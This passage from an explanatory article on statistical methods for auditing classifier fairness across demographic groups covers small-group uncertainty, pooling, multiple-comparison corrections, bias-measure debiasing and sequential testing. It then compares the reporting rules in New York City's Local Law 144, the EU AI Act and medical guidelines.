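Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 10 points on the COMPAS data and on census data, splitting each at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set, but their test never found a violation. For one large group in the census data, the gap was below the limit, but their test found it significant. They count this as a violation that the limit missed, though the gap may have been too small to matter.

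The threshold of 30 seems to matter little. On the census data, the test found 1,159 violations in total when it switched to the Wald version at one case per count, and about 1,097 when the threshold was 10 or more.

The prior matters much more in the smallest groups. For a group of two people in the census data, the Wald interval for the difference in positive predictions ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for so few people. A flat prior gave an interval of −19.0 to 48.8 points, and one of the priors based on the training data gave −24.0 to 1.4. In a group this small, the choice of prior largely determines the upper end, and a company auditing its own product could choose a prior that favours the product. For a group of 210 people, all the intervals were nearly the same. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that even a flat prior is a modelling choice.

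A prior doesn't help with groups below a certain size either. If 90% of all people get a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before the test can find that the group is disadvantaged. In a smaller group, the probability that everyone gets a negative prediction by chance is too high (for 35 people, it is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the range of sizes below such a minimum a "no-power zone". Similarly, if a classifier is right for 90% of people overall, an auditor needs about 35 people from a group, all classified correctly, to conclude that it works better for them.

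### Borrowing from other groups

Partial pooling uses results from other groups to make the estimate for a small group more stable. The statistician assumes that the groups' accuracies vary around a common average and estimates from the data how much they vary. Each group's estimate then moves towards the average, and the estimates for small groups move furthest.

Suppose that the other groups suggest an accuracy of 90%, and that the model gives this expectation the same weight as 100 cases. The estimate for group B becomes

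(83 + 90) / (100 + 100) = 86.5%

Group A stays at 90%, so the estimated gap falls from 7 points to 3.5. If the auditor had tested 1,000 people from group B and the classifier had got 830 right, the estimate would have been 83.6%, because the data would have outweighed the expectation.

Researchers have used this idea in several ways. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies it to tests of AI models, where it reduces the noise from tasks with few questions. *Model-based metrics* (2021) estimates a model's performance for small groups, often with more accurate estimates and much narrower confidence intervals than the group's own data would give. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) combines each group's own result with a prediction from a regression, and the combination was consistently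 more precise than either alone. Such a regression might use people's age or the quality of their photographs to predict how often the classifier is right.

These methods can be right on average and still mislead an audit. They assume that a small group resembles the others, or that the regression holds for it too, but the audit is meant to find out whether the group is different. If the classifier's true accuracy for group B is 83%, pooling has hidden half of the gap. These methods are most misleading for small groups with unusually poor results, which an auditor most needs to find.

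Pooling also makes the estimates for different groups depend on one another, and *Model-based metrics* notes that this can complicate measuring the disparity between them. The usual formula for a gap's standard error adds the two groups' variances, which is correct only if the estimates are independent. An auditor who pools therefore has to calculate the gap's uncertainty from the whole model, and should publish the unpooled accuracies as well.

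### Synthetic test cases

Another approach is to generate artificial members of the small group. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generative model on a real test set, used it to create as many cases for each small group as the largest group had, and measured a classifier's accuracy on those cases. They checked the results against a much larger held-out set of real data. For combinations of two characteristics, such as race and sex, the average error of the accuracy estimates was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the original test set.

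The method transfers patterns from the whole data set to the small group, so it assumes that the generative model has learned how the small group's features relate to its outcomes. If a disease has different symptoms in group B and the test set has only ten people from B, the generative model will probably give many of the artificial patients group A's symptoms. The classifier will then seem to perform better for group B than it does.

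Van Breugel and colleagues say the method can fail when there are only a handful of real cases. They also excluded combinations with fewer than 100 cases from the comparison, so it doesn't cover the rarest groups.

Synthetic data can also make results look more certain than they are. An auditor could generate 10,000 artificial people from group B, enter that number in the sample-size formula and report a minimum detectable gap of 3 points, although the information still comes from the same few real people. Van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generators and measure how much their results differ. Their intervals contained the true accuracy more often than bootstrap intervals did. But all the generators are trained on the same real test set, so an unrepresentative sample could bias them all in the same way.

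### Rules that leave small groups out

Many audits don't test groups below a minimum size. Roy and colleagues' procedure flags such groups instead of testing them, and some laws let auditors leave very small groups out. A minimum makes sense because the normal approximation fails in tiny groups, each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, and publishing results for a group of three people may reveal who they are.

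But a minimum group size has the same weakness as a fixed limit on gaps, because one number can't suit every case. An audit needs fewer people to detect a larger gap. The benchmark that Buolamwini and Gebru rejected had 22 darker-skinned women. If IBM's classifier had true error rates of 35% for them and 6% for the other 478 people, roughly its rates in *Gender Shades*, Fisher's exact test would have found a significant difference about nine times out of ten. A rule that dropped groups of fewer than 30 would have excluded these women, even though the classifier had its highest error rate on them.

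Some fairness measures hide gaps for small groups in less obvious ways. One rule that Ferrara and colleagues discuss multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population before comparing the result with a limit. A 50-point gap for 1% of people scores lower (0.5) than a 2-point gap for half of the population (1). Merging small groups can also hide gaps. If a classifier is right for 95% of one group and 65% of another of the same size, their combined accuracy is 80%, which is 15 points off for each group.

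Leaving small groups out also weakens the incentive to collect data about them, just as relying on a significance test gives auditors a reason to keep the audit small. Listing a small group as unresolved at least shows readers that data is missing. The entry can give the number of people, the confidence interval and the minimum detectable gap. If the classifier was right for eight people in a group of ten, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, and few readers would take that as evidence that there is no gap. If privacy rules out publishing the counts, auditors can still name the group and report that it had too few people.

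*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests looking for other kinds of evidence when an auditor suspects harm in a group too small to test. The auditor can examine which features the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome through them, and how the organization actually makes decisions. For example, if a hospital's model relies on a sensor that reads dark skin poorly, an auditor can establish that before there are enough patients to show a significant accuracy gap.

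## Comparing many groups at once

An audit that keeps its small groups has to make many comparisons, and each one is another opportunity for chance to produce a gap. Suppose an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 threshold, and the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. The probability of at least one significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Ten groups form 45 pairs to compare. If the groups are equally large, the probability of at least one false alarm among these pairs is about 63%. The formula would give 90% because it treats the pairs as independent, but pairs that share a group aren't. Intersectional groups such as older black women, which combine several characteristics, are far more numerous. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 in a plausible European audit that covers three yes-or-no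 characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 130 of these groups even if none had a real gap.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Suppose the auditor compares ten groups with group A. One of them is group B, whose 7-point gap had a p-value of 0.030 in the chi-square test. The table lists the six smallest p-values in order, with the limit for each under three common corrections. The other four p-values are all above 0.10.

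| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.030 (group B) | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six gaps are significant. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which leaves only one significant gap. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which leaves two significant gaps. Both methods keep the probability of even one false alarm at or below 5%, however the comparisons are related. Holm's method never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni's, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to explain.

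The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It ranks the 10 p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank, divided by 10. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value, which here makes four. The method allows a few false alarms in exchange for finding more real gaps. It requires the comparisons to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

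None of the three methods flags group B. Its data haven't changed, but a p-value of 0.030 is unremarkable when it is the fifth smallest of ten.

### Why summaries of many groups are too high

Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of people in each of five groups, and an auditor tests 100 people from each. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. The max-min gap compares the luckiest sample with the unluckiest, so it averages about 7 points even though the true gap is zero. With ten such groups it averages about 9.

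Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six summaries of group performance:

- the highest value minus the lowest
- the highest value divided by the lowest
- the largest distance of any group from the average
- the average distance from the average
- the variance between groups
- the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality

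In simulations of 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups, all six summaries were too high on average. The error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less equal across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even when the true differences are the same size.

For the variance, the size of the error has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract that average, a correction that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954. For Classifier 1 in the earlier example, the four groups have accuracies of 90%, 83%, 88% and 92%:

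- Measured variance: 0.00149, a standard deviation of 3.9 points
- Average squared standard error: 0.00048, mostly from group B
- Corrected variance: 0.00149 − 0.00048 = 0.00101, a standard deviation of 3.2 points

The result can be negative when the groups are similar, and Lum and colleagues then report zero. (This cut-off brings back a little of the upward error.)

An ordinary bootstrap interval around the corrected variance is still too high. The measured accuracies already contain sampling error, and resampling adds a second dose of about the same size. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimate subtracts both, by replacing each group's squared standard error, p(1 − p)/n, with

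2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

where p is the group's accuracy in the resampled data. They tested the method on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% bootstrap interval never contained the true variance of zero when they used the uncorrected or the once-corrected estimate. With the double correction, it did so 99.7% of the time. When the groups really differed, the three methods succeeded 15%, 68% and 95% of the time.

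The correction changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and compared its true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested large disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The rates may still differ between groups, but the evidence for a difference was weaker than the uncorrected intervals suggested.

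A corrected variance can also be small when one group has much lower accuracy than the rest. If a classifier is 90% accurate on each of 99 groups and 50% accurate on the hundredth, the standard deviation between groups is only 4 points, but the max-min gap is 40.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes another summary, which averages only the part of each group's gap that lies beyond its margin of error. Group B's Newcombe interval was 0.6 to 15.7 points, so Group B would contribute 0.6 points. A group whose interval includes zero contributes nothing. The weakness is that splitting a badly served group into pieces too small to test would lower the average.

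### Simulating the max-min gap under chance

An auditor who prefers the max-min gap can keep it and work out how large it would be by chance. For Classifier 1, whose max-min gap was 9 points, the simulation works like this:

1. Assume that all four groups have the same accuracy, and estimate it from everyone together: 1,795 right out of 2,000, or 89.75%.
2. For each group, draw a random number of right answers, using that accuracy and the group's real size (1,000, 100, 400 and 500).
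3. Calculate the max-min gap of the simulated accuracies.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and count how often the simulated gap is at least 9 points.

The simulated gap averages about 3.8 points and exceeds 9 points about 1.5% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.015. The 95th percentile is a little over 7 points. The six pairs need no correction, because the simulation already takes the largest difference each time. The result suggests that the four groups do not all have the same accuracy, but it does not identify which ones differ.

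Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, used this method to study bias in language models. They had the models play characters with different social backgrounds, 100 for each background, and compared how often the characters made a given choice, such as evacuating before a flood. They counted a difference only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated differences. Unlike a fixed limit, this one rises with the number of groups compared. For choices that half of the characters make, it would be about 17 points across their three gender identities and 20 points across their six racial and ethnic groups.

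### Certifying and flagging

A p-value for the max-min gap doesn't show how well the classifier works for each group. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to produce bounds that hold for all groups at once, even if the groups overlap. They measure each group's disparity as its performance minus a target, such as the average for everyone. In outline:

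1. Draw a new sample from the whole test set with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the resampled disparity is from the observed one, as a multiple of roughly that group's standard error.
3. Keep only the largest of these distances.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The 95th percentile of the largest distances becomes the multiplier for every group's bound.

The multiplier covers the largest error among all the groups, so all the bounds should hold at once in about 95% of audits. With four separate groups, the multiplier for two-sided intervals would be about 2.5 instead of 1.96, and the rough interval for group B's accuracy would widen from 83% ± 7.4 points to 83% ± 9.4 points. When groups overlap, their errors tend to be correlated. The bootstrap accounts for this and can give narrower intervals than Bonferroni, which ignores it.

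Standard errors are unreliable for very small groups, so Cherian and Candès blend each group's variance with that of the whole population and treat any group below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, as if it had that share. Their guarantee also holds only for large samples. In one simulation with 1,275 overlapping groups, bounds meant to hold for all groups at once 90% of the time did so 81% to 85% of the time with 100 to 400 test cases, and 88% of the time with 1,600.

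They use these methods to certify that a group's disparity is tolerable or to flag that it exceeds a tolerance. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the probability of issuing even one false certificate. For flags, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of flags that are false.

Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to the COMPAS records of 6,781 defendants, searching several dozen combinations of race, sex and age for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. With a false discovery rate of 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The high false positive rate that ProPublica reported for black defendants was concentrated among the younger ones. Cherian and Candès also certified, with 90% confidence, that black defendants labelled high-risk were at least 1.87 points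 more likely to reoffend than white defendants with the same label. But the label was at least 5 points less reliable than average for women, which a comparison by race alone would miss.

Other researchers use "certify" differently. Tang and colleagues, whose tolerance-based audit assumes that a gap is acceptable until the data show otherwise, use it for finding violations, which Cherian and Candès would call flagging. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace the bootstrap with a much faster method whose intervals were more accurate in their simulations. However, they certify fairness whenever the test fails to find a disparity, so a very small audit would almost always produce a certificate. Before relying on a certificate, a reader should check whether the company had to show that the gap was small or only needed the test not to find a large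 one.

### Monitoring results as they arrive

Testing a single gap repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many groups does. If an auditor checks a fair classifier ten times as data accumulate, using an ordinary test at the 0.05 threshold each time, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the classifier is unfair. For an accuracy gap, the gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round the auditor checks one new case from group A and one from group B, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

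1 + λ × (score in A − score in B)

where λ is a stake that the gambler chose before seeing the two results. With a stake of 0.3, the money grows by 30% if the classifier is right only for the person from A, shrinks by 30% if it is right only for the person from B, and otherwise stays the same.

If the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, the gambler's expected gains and losses balance, so the expected total stays at 1 unit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, or 5%. The auditor can therefore check the total after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20 units.

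If the true accuracies are 90% and 83%, the best stake is about 0.3. The money then grows by about 1% per round and reaches 20 after about 285 rounds on average. An ordinary test needs 371 people per group for 80% power. This comparison favors the gambler, who wouldn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake using earlier results, which takes extra rounds. Halving the gap also roughly quadruples the expected number of rounds, so small gaps still take a long time to find.

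The method can also test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, and it can handle changes in the model or the population. Borderline cases are still difficult. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which develops another test with stopping rules, notes that results remain ambiguous near a regulatory limit. Monitoring 20 groups this way still gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so the 20-unit target needs to be higher, for example 400 for a Bonferroni correction.

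### Groups that a program discovers

All of these methods need a list of groups, and the list can miss the people whom a classifier serves worst. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect an enlarged heart in 223,228 chest X-rays. They then used a clustering program to sort images into 15 groups, based on the classifier's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. They compared these with 17 conventional groups defined from patient records by characteristics such as sex, age, race, other illnesses and the angle of the X-ray.

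The tests compared each group with the rest of the 22,281-image test set, using a pooled two-proportion z-test with a Bonferroni correction.

| | Discovered groups | Conventional groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 15 | 17 |
| Accuracy, lowest to highest | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity (true positive rate), lowest to highest | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
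| Significant accuracy gaps | 11 | 8 |
| Significant sensitivity gaps | 7 | 6 |

They let the program find the groups in one set of images and tested the gaps in another. This matters because a program that searches thousands of possible groups will find some with many errors by chance, and a test on the same images would treat that luck as evidence. Cherian and Candès recommend the same split when the number of possible groups is unlimited. (The tests count images, not patients, and the data include front and side views, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small.)

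The larger gaps in the discovered groups result partly from how the program found them. The clustering program used the classifier's own predictions, so it could collect positive predictions in one group and negative predictions in others. In the worst group, accuracy was 61%, sensitivity 98% and specificity (true negative rate) 2%, so the classifier labelled nearly every image positive. When every prediction is positive, accuracy equals the share of images that are truly positive, and that share was also 61%, the highest in any discovered group. Any classifier whose positive predictions are less reliable than its negative ones could produce a cluster like this, even if it treated every kind of patient alike.

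Other discovered groups are more informative. One consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it. Another, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers, a group missing from the conventional list. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on 200 images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That gain is about one standard error of an accuracy measured on 200 images, so it is weak evidence that the retraining worked. Some groups had no recognizable common feature, and a doctor would have to examine the images to check for one.

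The choice of test also affects whether such searches detect gaps. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), an audit method that looks for subgroups on which a model performs poorly, a permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate gaps, while a fluctuation test often found them. The fluctuation test kept high power even when the smaller group made up only 20% of the 500 cases.

### Small groups and the cost of correction

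Correcting for many comparisons makes harm to small groups harder to detect. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons reduces the power of Welch's test in the running example from about 44% to about 11%. With a correction for the 2,592 groups in Himmelreich and colleagues' example, the power falls below 1%.

The number of people needed rises more slowly than the number of comparisons. For 80% power, each group needs 371 people for one comparison, about 705 for 20 and about 1,230 for 2,592. A company with millions of users can easily test that many people from its large groups, but an intersectional group may not have 1,230 people. Corrections also raise the minimum size at which a group can show any significant result, which Ferrara and colleagues calculated for small groups. For a classifier that is right for 90% of people overall, the smallest group that can show a significant advantage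 rises from about 35 people to 64 with 20 comparisons and 110 with 2,592.

A company that expects a gap for one group could add dozens of comparisons that nobody asked for, and the stricter threshold may then hide the gap. This is a strong argument against correcting for every comparison in an audit.

But false alarms also do harm. Lum and colleagues point out that developers who retrain a model in response to an exaggerated disparity may make it worse for every group. An audit that flags 130 groups by chance also gives the company a good reason to ignore all of its flags, including the real ones. When a group is so small that only a very large measured gap can reach significance, the gaps that do are usually larger than the true ones.

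Weighting each gap by the group's size avoids false alarms in small groups. But it can hide large gaps in them, and Himmelreich and colleagues point out that it discourages data collection. If a group makes up 1% of the data and has a gap of 70 points, the weighted gap is 0.7 points. Collecting more data from the group until it makes up 2% doubles the weighted gap, although the classifier hasn't changed.

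They propose judging a classifier by whether it is good enough for every group, and describe two ways to do so. An optimist assumes that the classifier is good enough until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist assumes the opposite. In practice, the optimist takes the upper end of each group's confidence interval, the pessimist takes the lower end, and each reports the lowest figure among the groups. For Classifier 1, group B determines both figures, and the optimist reports 89% and the pessimist 77%. If the auditor tested 1,000 people from group B and the classifier were still right for 83%, the optimist's figure would fall to 85% and the pessimist's would rise to 81%. As with significance tests and equivalence tests, the first rule rewards a company for a small audit and the second for a large one. (In Himmelreich and colleagues' experiments on 18 public data sets, both figures tended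 to rise with more data, but part of the reason was that the extra data also trained the models.)

The pessimist's rule also needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the only claim is that the classifier is good enough for every group. A classifier that isn't good enough for one group can pass only if the test for that group gives the wrong result, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other groups there are. But when there are many groups, the rule can reject good classifiers. If a classifier has an 80% chance of passing for each of 20 independent groups, it has only about a 1% chance of passing for all of them.

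Testing in two stages is probably the best compromise. The auditor first names a few groups where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and corrects for multiple comparisons only among those. All the other groups go through a screening test without a strict correction, and a flag leads only to a second audit with new people. With 20 independent groups and no real gaps, the probability that any group shows a significant gap in the same direction in both audits is about 2.5%, compared with 64% for one audit. The second audit can also spend its whole budget on the flagged groups. But this doesn't help a group that has no more people to test, and the screening test will still miss many real gaps in groups that small.

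## What laws, standards and guidelines ask audits to report

Most companies will report what a law, a regulator or a journal requires, and the requirements differ widely. New York City has detailed rules for auditing hiring software, but the audit doesn't measure accuracy. The EU's AI Act covers accuracy by group but doesn't specify a method. Medical reporting guidelines are the most specific about uncertainty, but authors can mostly ignore them unless a journal requires them.

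### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States.

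*Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The groups are each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of sex and racial or ethnic category.

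None of these figures depends on whether the tool's decisions were correct. Suppose the classifier in the running example screens job applicants, and the positives are people who would do the job well. In version 2, it finds 70% of the good candidates in group A and only 50% in group B. But it selects 180 of 1,000 people from group A and 17 of 100 from group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.94. In version 1, where group B has more good candidates, it selects 18% of group A and 37% of group B, so group A's impact ratio is 0.49. The accuracy gap is 7 points in both versions, but the published summary would show almost no disparity in version 2 and a large disparity in version 1 against group A, for which the classifier is more accurate.

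An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but still has to publish its size and selection rate and justify the exclusion. A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small. The city gives an example with 168 applicants in which some groups have only four members. Those groups each make up 2.4% of applicants, so the auditor has to calculate their impact ratios, and one ratio of 0.67 comes from selecting two women out of four. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though its selection rate would be known to within a percentage point.

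In another of the city's examples, which has 2,571 applicants, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of the 17. The auditor could exclude them because they are 0.7% of the data. The 95% Wilson interval for their selection rate is 22% to 64%, and one more selection would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules don't require the interval, so the summary would either omit the ratio or show one that looks like a failure.

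(The same example shows why counts are worth publishing. One table has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, and an impact ratio of 0.97. The table that splits them by sex adds up to 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio 0.84. All the other rows agree.)

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) lets an auditor use test data if they think there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The guidance doesn't define statistical significance, and the department hasn't set requirements for it or for the test data, although the summary must explain where the data came from.

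Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 may keep using the tool under it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's purpose is disclosure, so it depends on employers publishing their audits. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published report is breaking it.

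The law firm WilmerHale tells companies in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. The warning is about the department's work in general.

### The federal guidelines behind the city's rules

New York City took much of its method from the 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. When it adopted the rules, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) wrote that the calculations were consistent with the guidelines' section on adverse impact. But the city left out the parts of that section that deal with chance. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 might not count as adverse impact if it was based on small numbers and wasn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 could count if the difference was both statistically and practically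 significant.

The guidelines were also about individual jobs and included a check that came close to measuring accuracy. If one group scored lower on a test, employers were supposed to study, where technically feasible, whether the difference in scores matched a difference in job performance.

The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from the human resources association SHRM, describes the measure as a final rule. The agency also voted that day to end the annual reports in which tens of thousands of companies list their workers by demographic group, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

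The second vote could complicate Local Law 144, because the city defines its racial, ethnic and sex categories as the ones employers must use in those federal reports. The city's law doesn't depend on the EEOC, and auditors can keep using the same categories, but the city will probably have to rewrite the definition.

### Accuracy by group in the EU AI Act

Unlike the New York law, the EU's AI Act covers correctness. Developers of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and education, must write technical documentation for regulators. Annex IV requires it to include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is meant to be used. The documentation must also cover the test data, the metrics and any potentially discriminatory impacts. The instructions for users must state the system's accuracy and, when appropriate,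 its performance for specific groups.

In the running example, a developer would therefore have to report something like 90% and 83%. The Act doesn't specify which groups to compare, how many people to test or how large a gap is tolerable, and it doesn't explicitly require a confidence interval. A developer could report 83% for group B without mentioning that the figure is based on only 100 people, although a regulator might notice this in the section on test data.

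European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. They have been drafting prEN 18283, a standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A default margin or minimum sample size in such a standard would probably become common practice quickly, for the same reason that the four-fifths rule did.

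None of this binds developers yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) still gives that date. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) reports that a political agreement has since postponed the duties while the standards and guidance are finished.

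### Medicine, biometrics and model cards

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies of models that predict medical outcomes, asks researchers to report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. They should also explain how they chose the sample size, give the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, and describe missing data.

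STARD-AI, published in 2025, serves a similar purpose for studies of diagnostic tests that use AI. It builds on an older checklist that requires authors to publish a table of the test's results against the true diagnoses, which for a yes-or-no test is the confusion matrix. Authors must also report how precise their accuracy estimates are and distinguish planned analyses from those added later. This distinction matters most for audits that compare many groups.

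The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals and break the results down by characteristics such as sex, age and race. Even final FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer who ignores it can expect questions when applying to sell a device.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is a standard for measuring and reporting how two kinds of error in biometric systems differ between demographic groups. A false match occurs when the system decides that two different people are the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to recognize someone. Both rates are needed for face recognition because the errors cause different harms. A false match can lead to the arrest of the wrong person, while a false non-match can lock someone out of their phone.

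*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed publishing a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card describes the model's intended use, the relevant groups, the metrics, the cut-off, and the evaluation data. It should report results for each group and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. Publishing a card is voluntary, and its author chooses the metrics and groups, so a card can follow the template and still omit the worst gap.

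| Text | What it covers for each group | Does it measure correctness? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates, impact ratios | No | In force |
| 1978 US guidelines | Selection rates, with attention to significance | Mostly no | EEOC has voted to rescind |
| EU AI Act | Accuracy, discriminatory impacts | Yes | High-risk duties postponed |
| FDA draft guidance | Device performance | Yes | Not binding |
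| TRIPOD+AI | Model performance with intervals | Yes | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy and bias | Yes | Voluntary, unless a journal requires it |
| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | False match and false non-match rates | Yes | Voluntary |
| Model cards | Whatever metrics the author chooses | Usually | Voluntary |

Only one text in the table currently obliges companies to publish figures for each group, and those figures don't measure correctness. The practical reason is that an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't calculate the tool's accuracy for them. It can calculate selection rates, because these require only a record of whom it selected. Accuracy is easier to measure in medicine and face recognition, since a hospital can usually find out later whether its patients were ill, and a face recognition tester knows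 who is in each picture.

### Tools that pass when auditors pool the data

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. For each position, a model scores how closely an applicant's play resembles that of people already doing the job, and pymetrics recommends applicants who score at least 0.5. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

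Across all positions, the company recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same result earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and a pooled z-test against the most-selected group gave a z of at least 1.96. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for the large number of tests.

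| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received about 26% of applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

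Pooling can hide such gaps because they run in different directions. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each kind of job. The tool selects 600 people from group A and 400 from group B for finance, and 400 from A and 600 from B for the warehouse. Each group has 1,000 selections out of 2,000 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.67. Accuracy gaps can cancel in the same way if an auditor pools results from several hospitals.

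Local Law 144 allows this kind of pooling. In the city's example, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, and the auditor merges it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of position. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure adverse impact for each position instead.

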